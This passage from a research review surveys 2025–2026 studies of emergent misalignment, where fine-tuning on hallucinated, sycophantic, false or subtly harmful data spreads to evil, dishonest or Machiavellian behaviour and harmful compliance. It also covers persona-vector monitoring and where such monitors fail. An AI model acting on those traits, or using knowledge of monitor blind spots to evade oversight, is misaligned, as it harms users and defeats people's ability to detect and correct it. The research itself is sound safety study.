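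A forecast from trait vectors would have to beat 0.58 to show that it predicts more than drift. Hunter and colleagues did not test such a forecast. In one condition they told Claude to assume that side effects follow the alignment between trait directions, but Claude had no vectors and had to guess the alignment from the traits' descriptions. Claude did not clearly predict better with any of the theories they supplied than with its own judgement.

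They did examine activations in an earlier version of the experiment, with 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base. For each fine-tune, they averaged the change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of these changes had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. About 52 per cent of each change's length lay along one shared direction, which alone contributes about 0.27 (0.52²) to the cosine between any two changes.

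After the researchers removed it, the directions for opposite traits were still no further apart than those for random pairs. Only one of the six behavioural factors in that version, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Traits that changed together in behaviour mostly did not have fine-tunes that moved the activations in similar directions.

These were directions of change, not trait vectors, so the experiment does not test the second claim directly. But a large shared change could move several projections at once, as in the worked example with the common direction c. When the evil projection rises after sycophancy training, researchers need a neutral fine-tune to compare against before they can tell whether the rise is related to sycophancy.

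Fine-tuning does not always raise these projections together, however. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, the model trained on human advice rose in its impolite, apathetic, humorous and evil projections but fell in its optimism projection. Two other kinds of training, one guided by reference answers and one using reinforcement learning, left the projections for all seven traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, within about 0.3 standard deviations of where they started.

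The same paper uses projections to measure changes in a model's text separately from changes in its processing. Researchers can measure changes in the text by passing each model's replies through one fixed model, and changes in processing by passing the same text through each model. For the model trained with reference answers, the shift along the Assistant Axis was almost zero (−0.06 standard deviations) by the first method and −0.63 by the second. Studies that use different methods may therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same fine-tune has shifted a trait at all.

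### Hallucination training and harmful requests

The November 2026 audit *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* provides the clearest sign that hallucination training affects more than hallucination. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on either sycophantic or hallucinated replies, then counted how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench.

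Tang and colleagues were studying *preventative steering*, a method from the 2025 work and its follow-up. Researchers add a trait vector to the residual stream while the model trains on bad data, and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, there is less pressure on the weights to encode it. Tang and colleagues varied the strength from 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning, to 3. The first three columns of figures in the table give compliance on HarmBench, and the last gives hallucination scores.

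| Model | Sycophancy data, no vector | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, vector at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Every model scored at least 43 points higher on compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on hallucination data than after fine-tuning on sycophancy data. Adding the hallucination vector during training on the hallucination data removed most of that compliance but much less of the hallucination. Most of the fall in compliance came at vector strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

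The vector evidently affects what the model learns about refusing. It is less clear that it affects refusal more than hallucination, because the hallucination scores started near the maximum of 100 and could stay there even if the underlying tendency weakened considerably. The audit also didn't test a random vector, which might have hindered the learning of harmful compliance as well.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. At full strength, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8 to 12 per cent in Llama, fell from 20 to 14 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and was unchanged in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent on another set of unsafe prompts and fell slightly on a third. A test of cross-trait effects that used only one benchmark for harm could therefore have shown an increase, a decrease or no change.

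Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers did not measure HarmBench compliance in the original models, so the results show a difference between the two datasets but not how much either one raised compliance. They also did not score the hallucination models for sycophancy or the sycophancy models for hallucination.

The audit has no evil condition either. *Character as a Latent Variable* offers a rough substitute, although it framed the harmful requests to suit each character. After fine-tuning, the evil and hallucinating versions of Qwen2.5-14B each gave usable harmful help in response to 81 per cent of these requests, and the sycophantic version did so for 45 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 76 per cent for evil, 72 for hallucinating and 56 for sycophantic. The original models almost never complied. By this measure, hallucination training resembles evil training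 more than sycophancy training does. This may be because both hallucination datasets train the model to answer whatever it is asked, which is little evidence of malice.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked a question that bears on deception: whether training a model to give answers it represents as false makes it broadly misaligned. They build on the 2025 finding, as they report it, that training a model on invalid solutions to maths problems makes it more evil.

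A model wrote wrong answers to questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrote them to be more and more wrong, giving five levels of wrongness in each subject. A mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers is harmful.

After fine-tuning on the arithmetic answers, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 4 per cent of the time at the mildest level and more than 60 per cent at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the model's initial disbelief in the answers (correlations above 0.8). The models learned to state the wrong answers but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

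The researchers measured changes along eight persona vectors, which include evil, sycophancy, hallucination and dishonesty. The projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism changed most. They rose together in every subject, and rose further as the answers became more wrong. The behavioural tests scored only general misalignment, so they cannot show whether dishonest, overconfident and Machiavellian behaviour rose to match. Evil was not among the three, although the worst models gave misaligned answers most of the time.

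Next they checked whether projections of the training data, computed with the original model, could be used as a warning. This worked within a subject, where dishonesty projections rose with the level of wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty projection had a correlation of only 0.05 with misalignment, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for Machiavellianism. The subjects started from different baselines. Even very wrong answers about sport projected below zero on dishonesty, so a single threshold would have missed them.

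The 0.78 figure is among the few published results close to the second claim, because it links movement along one vector to something other than that vector's own trait. The 20 datasets behind it are not independent, since they include five versions of the same questions for each subject. The researchers also did not choose a single vector in advance, and the best of several vectors will tend to look more predictive than it is.

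In a second, harder test of the vectors, the researchers trained the model on false versions of well-known facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. In one dataset, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent account of a world where the falsehood was true. The researchers removed the instructions and the account before training, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers.

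Both datasets taught the same falsehood, but the first caused more misalignment on nearly all of the 12 facts. Misalignment was also higher when a truth probe showed that the model still represented the original fact as true. This correlation was 0.96 for the first kind of dataset and 0.80 for the second, leaving out Pluto, on which the model was more misaligned than the probe predicted.

Both datasets projected higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but by similar amounts. If the projections predicted a profile of behaviour, they should have differed between the two datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the vectors detect falsehood but do not predict how much misalignment it will cause.

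Their results for individual facts are less consistent. On all seven facts they analysed this way, the more harmful dataset projected higher on sycophancy, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the sycophancy vector picked up the obedient tone of a model following orders to assert something. The less harmful dataset tended to project higher on evil, and clearly did so on three facts. A monitor that relied on the evil projection would therefore have ranked some of these datasets in the wrong order.

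### Features that rise together

Trait vectors can detect only the traits researchers thought to extract. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to search more broadly in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a matching version on good advice from the same field. They then ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and subtracted one set of feature activations from the other to remove the effect of the subject matter.

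The harmful versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17 to 35 per cent of the time. In all four models, features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and "jailbreak" personas became more active. (A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions.) Features for refusal, empathy, crisis support and the assistant's own identity became less active.

This is good evidence that features linked to several kinds of bad behaviour rise in the same fine-tuned model. Sycophancy and hallucination were not among the recurring categories, but their absence means little because the researchers sorted the features by hand and prioritised categories from earlier work. Most of the 200 features that rose most in each comparison had no obvious connection to alignment.

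Averages also cannot show whether the features become active in the same replies. If half of a model's replies became sarcastic and the other half manipulative, both averages would rise even though no reply was both. Correlating the features across individual replies would show whether they occur together, and the same check would be useful for trait vectors.

Vetter and colleagues steered each well-behaved model with about 30 promising features, and roughly a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest, a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, well above the rate from fine-tuning. But features that had risen more during fine-tuning were no more effective at causing misalignment. Ranking traits by how far their projections moved could therefore give the wrong order of importance.

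*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) links a single feature to several misaligned behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B after training on risky financial advice. This feature was the closest to the persona directions tested, but its cosines with the toxic and refusal personas were only 0.171 and 0.175. Each of those directions captures about 3 per cent of the feature's squared length, so a large shift along the feature would change the projection onto either persona vector only slightly.

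### Harmful conduct and self-description

If a fine-tuned model takes on a consistently evil character, it should also describe itself as evil. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI or one of a harmful AI.

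Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the harmful description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved one every time, but these three also gave harmful answers to 65 to 97 per cent of the test questions when the researchers took the worst of ten attempts. On a separate self-rating scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so their self-assessments had shifted, but far less than their behaviour.

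The researchers then computed two directions in each model, one separating harmful answers from harmless ones and the other separating misaligned self-ratings from aligned ones. The cosine similarity between them was close to zero in every model, and probes for one did not reliably detect the other. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this explains how a model's behavior can differ from its self-description.

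But the cosine was just as low in the three models whose behavior matched their self-descriptions, so a near-zero cosine between the two directions does not predict whether fine-tuning will change both. The two sets of activations also came from different tasks, giving advice and self-rating, and differences in format can make related directions look unrelated.

The directions for harmful conduct were more similar across training sets. Their cosine similarities were 0.65 to 0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models, and 0.81 between the legal and security models. The medical model's direction had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, even though those two models described themselves in the opposite way from the medical model. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have similar directions for harmful conduct and still differ completely on a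 related trait.

### When the text and the projection disagree

All the evidence for the first claim above comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for results and lets it find its own way to achieve them. A small student project shows how, under reinforcement learning, a projection can fail to track the behaviour it is supposed to track.

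The project trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice science questions in which the user first stated a wrong answer as a belief. One version of the reward counted only correct answers. Another also subtracted a judge's score for how much the reply deferred to the user. In two runs with this penalty, judged deference fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but the projection on the sycophancy vector rose by 0.29 and 0.22. Rewarding correctness alone lowered deference by 3 points and left the projection unchanged.

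The rises were small, about a tenth of the projection's normal variation between prompts. They came from the wording of the replies, since the original model showed nearly the same rise when it processed them. The judge and the vector may also have measured different things. The judge scored deference to a stated belief, while the prompts used to build the vector also included instructions to flatter and validate. A polite correction of the user could therefore score low with the judge and high on the vector.

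A further run also penalised the projection. The projection fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, but judged deference fell by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. This mismatch would extend to related traits, because training that lowered the evil projection would also tend to lower the projections on any vectors that overlap with the evil vector, whether or not the model had become less deceptive or sycophantic.

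## Why traits change together

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad answer often changes its behaviour in other ways too. For example, models trained to hallucinate were more willing to help with harmful requests than models trained to be sycophantic. Researchers have proposed several explanations. A model might already have an internal representation of a bad or reckless writer, which many kinds of bad training data activate. The new behaviour might spread to any prompt that resembles the training prompts. Or the model's earlier training data might have included characters with both traits, so that learning one trait brings out the other. Controlled experiments support each explanation, but most of them measure general misalignment rather than how specific traits, such as evil and sycophancy, change together.

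### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026) looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model first wrote an ordinary answer to a question. It then read that answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects what the prompt said about the writer.

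Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and took the four main directions of difference in each. Four directions define a subspace, which contains all their combinations. The overlap between two subspaces with k directions each is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, θ₂ is the next smallest at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1. Random ones average k/d in a space of d dimensions, which is 4/5,120 or 0.0008 in this model. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, and all six pairs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

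Some overlap is unsurprising because the sample descriptions of the writer do not mention a domain, so the model probably read much the same description before medical answers as before code. Contrasts in style, such as formal against casual writing, overlapped even more across domains (0.801). Nadaf therefore tested whether the persona directions were really style directions. The combined persona subspace overlapped only slightly with the combined style subspace (0.182), so most of the persona subspace represents something other than style.

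The comparison covers only one trait, across four subjects. It could help explain why training on reckless financial advice leads to reckless medical advice, but it doesn't show that evil and sycophancy share a structure.

To test whether misalignment depends on the subspace, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at three layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

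The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf removed this subspace during training but not during testing, so the results show what the model learned without access to those directions.

| Change during training | Misaligned answers | Same training without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% | 27.7% |
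| Persona subspace removed, after taking out its overlap with the Assistant direction | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed, two passes through the data | 0.02% | 25.3% |
| Persona subspace removed, extreme-sports advice instead | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Weight updates blocked along the persona subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% |

The Assistant control was necessary because the subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant direction, so removing the subspace might have worked by disrupting the model's usual persona. The last row shows that the model can become misaligned without any weight updates directly along the subspace.

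Nadaf also added the main persona direction to the original model without fine-tuning it. When the added vector was 20 per cent as long as a typical activation, 5.6 per cent of answers were misaligned. At 30 per cent, the rate was 45.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

The removal experiment cannot show that the subspace links the narrow behaviour to the broad one, because the model also stopped giving the reckless financial advice it was trained on. The rate of that advice fell from 90 per cent to zero, and a model that has not learned the narrow behaviour has nothing to generalise. The model may just need these directions to imitate a bad adviser at all. Nadaf notes that the narrow and broad measures use the same alignment score, so anything that raises that score generally would reduce both.

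The random control is also weaker than it looks, because four random directions carry much less of a typical activation than the persona subspace does. Removing another heavily used subspace would have been a fairer comparison. Nadaf tested only one model. The subspace was extracted after post-training, so it is unknown when the subspace formed, though trait vectors form early in pretraining and the subspace plausibly did too. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The rest may come from outside the subspace, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

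Nadaf's explanation is that the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is writing, then behaves like that writer on every subject. If so, training on insecure code should cause less misalignment when the user requests it for a security course. The gradients at the first training step support this, as they favoured misaligned answers slightly more for ordinary insecure code than for the educational version. But this model's behaviour after full training contradicts the prediction, with misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time for the educational version and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the ordinary one.

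### The training method matters too

Even if the structure exists, training does not always use it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using either LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small, restricted update, or full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time. The fully fine-tuned models gave them 0.3 per cent of the time, close to the rate after training on secure code.

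LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed the activations differently. Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned answers. LoRA moved the model towards this direction, while full fine-tuning moved it away. On a separate set of texts, both methods moved the chat model away, but full fine-tuning moved it further.

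They suggest that a restricted update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the narrow task. Training on bad medical advice causes broader misalignment under either method, which they attribute to the advice being closer to the persona. Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4 per cent with the most restricted update to 1.3 per cent with the least restricted. But these were single runs, and the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did not show the same pattern.

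Removing the misalignment direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, so the direction affects behaviour. But steering away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice increased misalignment from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering with random directions did not increase misalignment.

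Subtracting a trait vector during training is the reverse of preventative steering, so training may strengthen the trait in the weights to compensate for the subtraction. Removing a subspace entirely, as Nadaf did, also blocks the training signal through it. A method that prevents two traits from rising together could therefore make them rise further if researchers subtract the vectors instead of removing the subspace.

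Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale for 73 per cent of its answers, compared with 19 per cent before training and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Answers to the same question from the same character also became less consistent. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code.

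If training makes characters less distinct, several traits could change at once without the model adopting one coherent evil character. Less distinct characters could also raise the cosine similarities between trait vectors extracted after training. But fine-tuning on secure code produced much of the same loss of consistency, so part of this effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

### Similarity to the training data

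Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that leave room for a harmful answer and recorded the original model's activation at the last token of each. They also averaged the activations for the training prompts. The distance between a prompt and the training data was

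distance = 1 − cos(x, m)

where x is the activation for the prompt and m is the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

After fine-tuning, evil scores fell with distance across 12 combinations of models and datasets, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not just a result of nearby prompts always producing worse answers.

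The correlation for individual prompts is probably much weaker. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the group averages. If r is the correlation for individual prompts and the scores vary independently around a straight line, the correlation R between averages of 20 satisfies

R² = r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20)

An R of −0.73 then corresponds to an r of about −0.23, so distance would explain about 5 per cent of the variation between individual prompts. The reported values are also from the best layer for each combination, although the negative correlation appears across many layers.

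Open-ended prompts may account for part of the result. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, they tended to be closer to the training data, and they also give a model more opportunity to say something harmful. This does not explain the result for insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not consistently closer.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in later alignment scores for individual questions. Because this prediction did not use the training prompts, it may partly reflect which questions any misaligned model would do badly on. In a separate test, fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar when a test prompt's original activations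 overlapped more with those for the training prompts.

Two prompts might also have linked effects because the model uses the same computation for both. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this idea with artificial tasks in several domains. Misalignment spread further between domains on tasks that the aligned model had learned well. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks may rely on computations common to all domains. If so, this explanation is partly a version of the shared-structure one.

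Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting models to be evil. For four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 when they instead told the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they showed those models eight evil answers. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to a general evil persona.

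The comparison does not rule out a persona that is only partly active. Training could make the persona more likely to appear on prompts like those in the training data, while an explicit instruction activates it on all prompts. The models also vary widely around the average of −0.08, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma.

Distance hardly predicts changes in the evil score when the meaning of a prompt stays the same. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question often changed the score considerably, but the correlation between this change and the change in distance was only −0.06 to −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to predict evil scores did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The relevant property is therefore movement in particular directions rather than closeness in general.

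### Do misalignment directions converge?

The two explanations conflict most directly over a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues. As Li and colleagues describe it, models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data. The aesthetic dataset in the table teaches a model unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The code versions present the same content as functions for the model to complete.

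| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

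Putting the same medical advice in a different format lowered the cosine to 0.46. As with evil vectors from different prompt formats, a low cosine does not necessarily mean that the underlying traits differ. Format also affected behaviour, with datasets in code format causing 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than the same content in ordinary conversation.

The similarity of 0.80 between the medical advice and aesthetic preferences directions is compatible with both explanations. Li and colleagues can attribute it to the datasets' shared conversational format, since one has dangerous content and the other harmless. Supporters of a shared structure can reply that datasets with such different content would be unlikely to produce the same direction unless it already existed in the model.

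Much of the evidence for convergence comes from datasets in the same format. Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random updates. All three datasets consist of answers to requests for advice. Weckauff and colleagues also used advice datasets when they found high cosines between directions for harmful conduct. These results are compatible with the low cosines for insecure code.

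The training method could explain another part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for the Olmo models, whereas Nadaf studied LoRA models. The 2025 study also took its direction from a LoRA model, according to Drake and Eberstadt. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that full fine-tuning on insecure code moves a model away from the misalignment direction, or at least less towards it than LoRA does. Using LoRA to repeat the comparison between medical advice and insecure code would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

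In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, Li and colleagues also found that removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28 per cent. This is good evidence that the second direction cannot replace the first. The reason misalignment rose is less clear, since the two directions are nearly perpendicular and the comparison does not include a random direction.

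Some common structure may exist without one universal direction. Drake and Eberstadt took the misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when random directions were added. A persona vector made with the 2025 method also caused misalignment, although it overlapped only modestly with their direction.

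### Associations learned from text

The previous experiments start with links between traits that a model already has. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created new ones. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the text. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours.

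Each of three characters has two behaviours, and fine-tuning targeted the first. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum research and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

In Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, the second behaviour then appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of responses to questions about it. It never appeared after the fine-tuning alone or after the documents alone, so testing the model before fine-tuning would not have revealed the link. A model trained on documents about Quanquer and then fine-tuned to express an interest in quantum research could start to say that it wanted to subjugate humanity, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned this.

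The effect depended on which preference Qwen was trained on. The second behaviour appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of responses after the researchers trained Qwen to prefer owls or quantum research, but in 0 to 10 per cent when they trained it to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls, or chemistry or AI instead of quantum research. Qwen may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents, because the instructions for writing about Acaciawl included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Ducky contained no such rule, but the effect was just as selective.

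Behaviours could also become linked indirectly. The researchers wrote more documents connecting the second behaviour to a third, such as a love of acacia trees to a love of the city of Gumi. No document mentioned the first and third behaviours together. Training on the first still produced the third in 100 per cent of responses for Acaciawl, 71 per cent for Quanquer and 64 per cent for Ducky. Two traits could therefore become linked in an ordinary model even if no training text described them together, which would make the cause hard to find.

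Fine-tuning was not needed to produce the second behaviour. After the model had read the documents, a system prompt that specified only the first behaviour produced the second in 45 to 56 per cent of responses. Steering with a vector for the first behaviour produced the second in up to 60, 90 and 70 per cent of responses for the three characters.

The researchers then tested whether this happened because the two vectors overlapped. At each layer, they made the first vector orthogonal to the second by subtracting the overlap. Steering with the adjusted vector still produced the second behaviour in up to 70, 80 and 60 per cent of responses. These rates are probably too high, because each is the best of many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten responses per combination. But a similar search in a model that had not been given the documents produced no such responses, so the cross-trait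 effect is real.

This suggests another way orthogonal vectors can affect each other's traits. Adding the vector for owls at one layer may lead later layers to compute that this is the character who loves acacia trees. Removing the acacia direction from the steering vector doesn't prevent those layers from producing it. Removing that direction from the activations at all later layers would test this explanation.

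The links did not always work in both directions. Training on the second behaviour produced the first in 100 per cent of responses for Acaciawl and 97 per cent for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. None of the training replies that discouraged friendships sounded like a rubber duck, and the researchers suggest that the model may have learned from them not to sound like one. The same process could explain some of the one-way effects that Hunter and colleagues found between ordinary traits. Examples written to show one trait also show normal levels of every other trait, and the model may learn those too.

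Researchers could also separate two linked behaviours once they knew about the link. Hahm and colleagues trained the model against 1,000 examples of the second behaviour before fine-tuning it on the first. The first behaviour still appeared in at least 98 per cent of responses, and the second disappeared. Unlike Nadaf's intervention, this prevented the side effect without stopping the fine-tuning from working.

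The experiment shows that text can create links between traits, but it does not show that text created the links in existing models. The documents repeatedly presented the link between each pair of traits as established fact, whereas ordinary text associates traits less directly, as when villains in fiction lie or flatterers turn out to be scheming. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such associations have the same effect in large-scale pretraining.

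### Traits that accompany rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning can link traits in another way, through associations in the answers the model already gives. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the trait score of an answer, T the average score, and ω the probability of the answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

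change in T = mean(ωs) − mean(s) = Cov(ω, s)

where the means are over answers from the model before the step. The second equality holds because the mean of ω is 1. A trait rises if answers that show it become more probable, even when the reward ignores the trait.

Suppose 20 per cent of answers are sycophantic and are correct more often than the rest. If rewarding correctness makes each sycophantic answer 1.2 times as likely and each other answer 0.95 times as likely, their share rises to 24 per cent.

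Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by how much a wrong hint changed the model's choices, and the equation closely tracked the change in sycophancy during training. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the equation is an identity and ω comes from the updated model. The equation accounts for each change after the fact but doesn't explain why the reward favoured those answers.

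The equation does suggest a prediction about pairs of traits. If training rewards trait A and changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its standardised score for A, the change in trait B, in standard deviations, is

η × corr(A, B)

where η is the size of the step. Rewarding B would change A by the same amount, so the effects should be symmetrical at first. This fits the more symmetrical side effects that Hunter and colleagues found under reinforcement learning. Real training cannot change the probability of each answer separately, so perfect symmetry is unlikely. Imitation of written examples need not follow this rule at all, since the examples may be ones the model would almost never have produced.

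### How the explanations could be told apart

Under all the explanations, some side effects could be predictable before fine-tuning, and related kinds of harmful advice should have similar effects. A shared structure, similar prompts, or an association between careless medical and financial advisers would each produce that similarity. Pairs of different traits are therefore more useful for telling the explanations apart. The predictions below for these pairs are inferences from the explanations, and none of the experiments tested them.

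| Training and test | Shared structure | Similar prompts | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for evil, test for deception | Deception rises on many subjects if both traits use the structure | Deception rises mainly on prompts like those in training | Deception rises if the model has read about evil characters who lie |
| Train for hallucination, test for harmful compliance | Compliance rises if invented facts suggest a reckless writer | Compliance rises most on harmful requests that resemble the training questions | Compliance rises if texts link inventing facts with ignoring rules |
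| Train for sycophancy, test for evil | Evil changes little if the structure represents malice but not eagerness to please | Any change in evil is greatest on prompts like those in training | Evil rises if the flatterers in the text are mostly scheming, and may fall if they are mostly kind |

Similarity between prompts cannot fully explain why traits change together. Hahm and colleagues generated the questions for owl, cat and eagle preferences in the same way, so the training prompts were about equally close to the questions about trees, but only the owl training made the model choose acacia trees often. The training answers must therefore help determine which trait changes, though distance between prompts may still predict which prompts show the change. Li and colleagues could reply that they set out to predict how evil spreads across prompts, not which other traits accompany it. A distance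 measure that included the training answers might also distinguish the owl training from the cat training.

Supporters of a shared structure can point out that Nadaf's subspace common to the four domains captured 89 per cent of the code subspace, which is hard to explain by advice format alone. Li and colleagues could answer that Nadaf removed the shared subspace only while training on financial and sports advice, and that the code subspace came from descriptions of a reckless writer rather than from training on insecure code. Removing the shared subspace while training a LoRA model on insecure code would address both points.

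Shared structure and learned associations may be two stages of the same process. A model that reads about many people who are reckless in several areas of life could learn a direction for recklessness and then use it for every subject. But not every association has to become a shared direction, since the owl and acacia result shows that two traits can be linked without their vectors overlapping.

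Researchers could test this by extracting the vectors for two unrelated traits before and after training a model on documents that link them. If the vectors move closer together, the text has created a common component. If one trait affects the other while the vectors stay apart, the link must lie in how later layers use them. To see whether the same holds for the traits they want to monitor, researchers could train separate copies of the model on evil, sycophantic, hallucinated and deceptive answers to the same questions, then score every copy for all four traits on both similar and dissimilar prompts.
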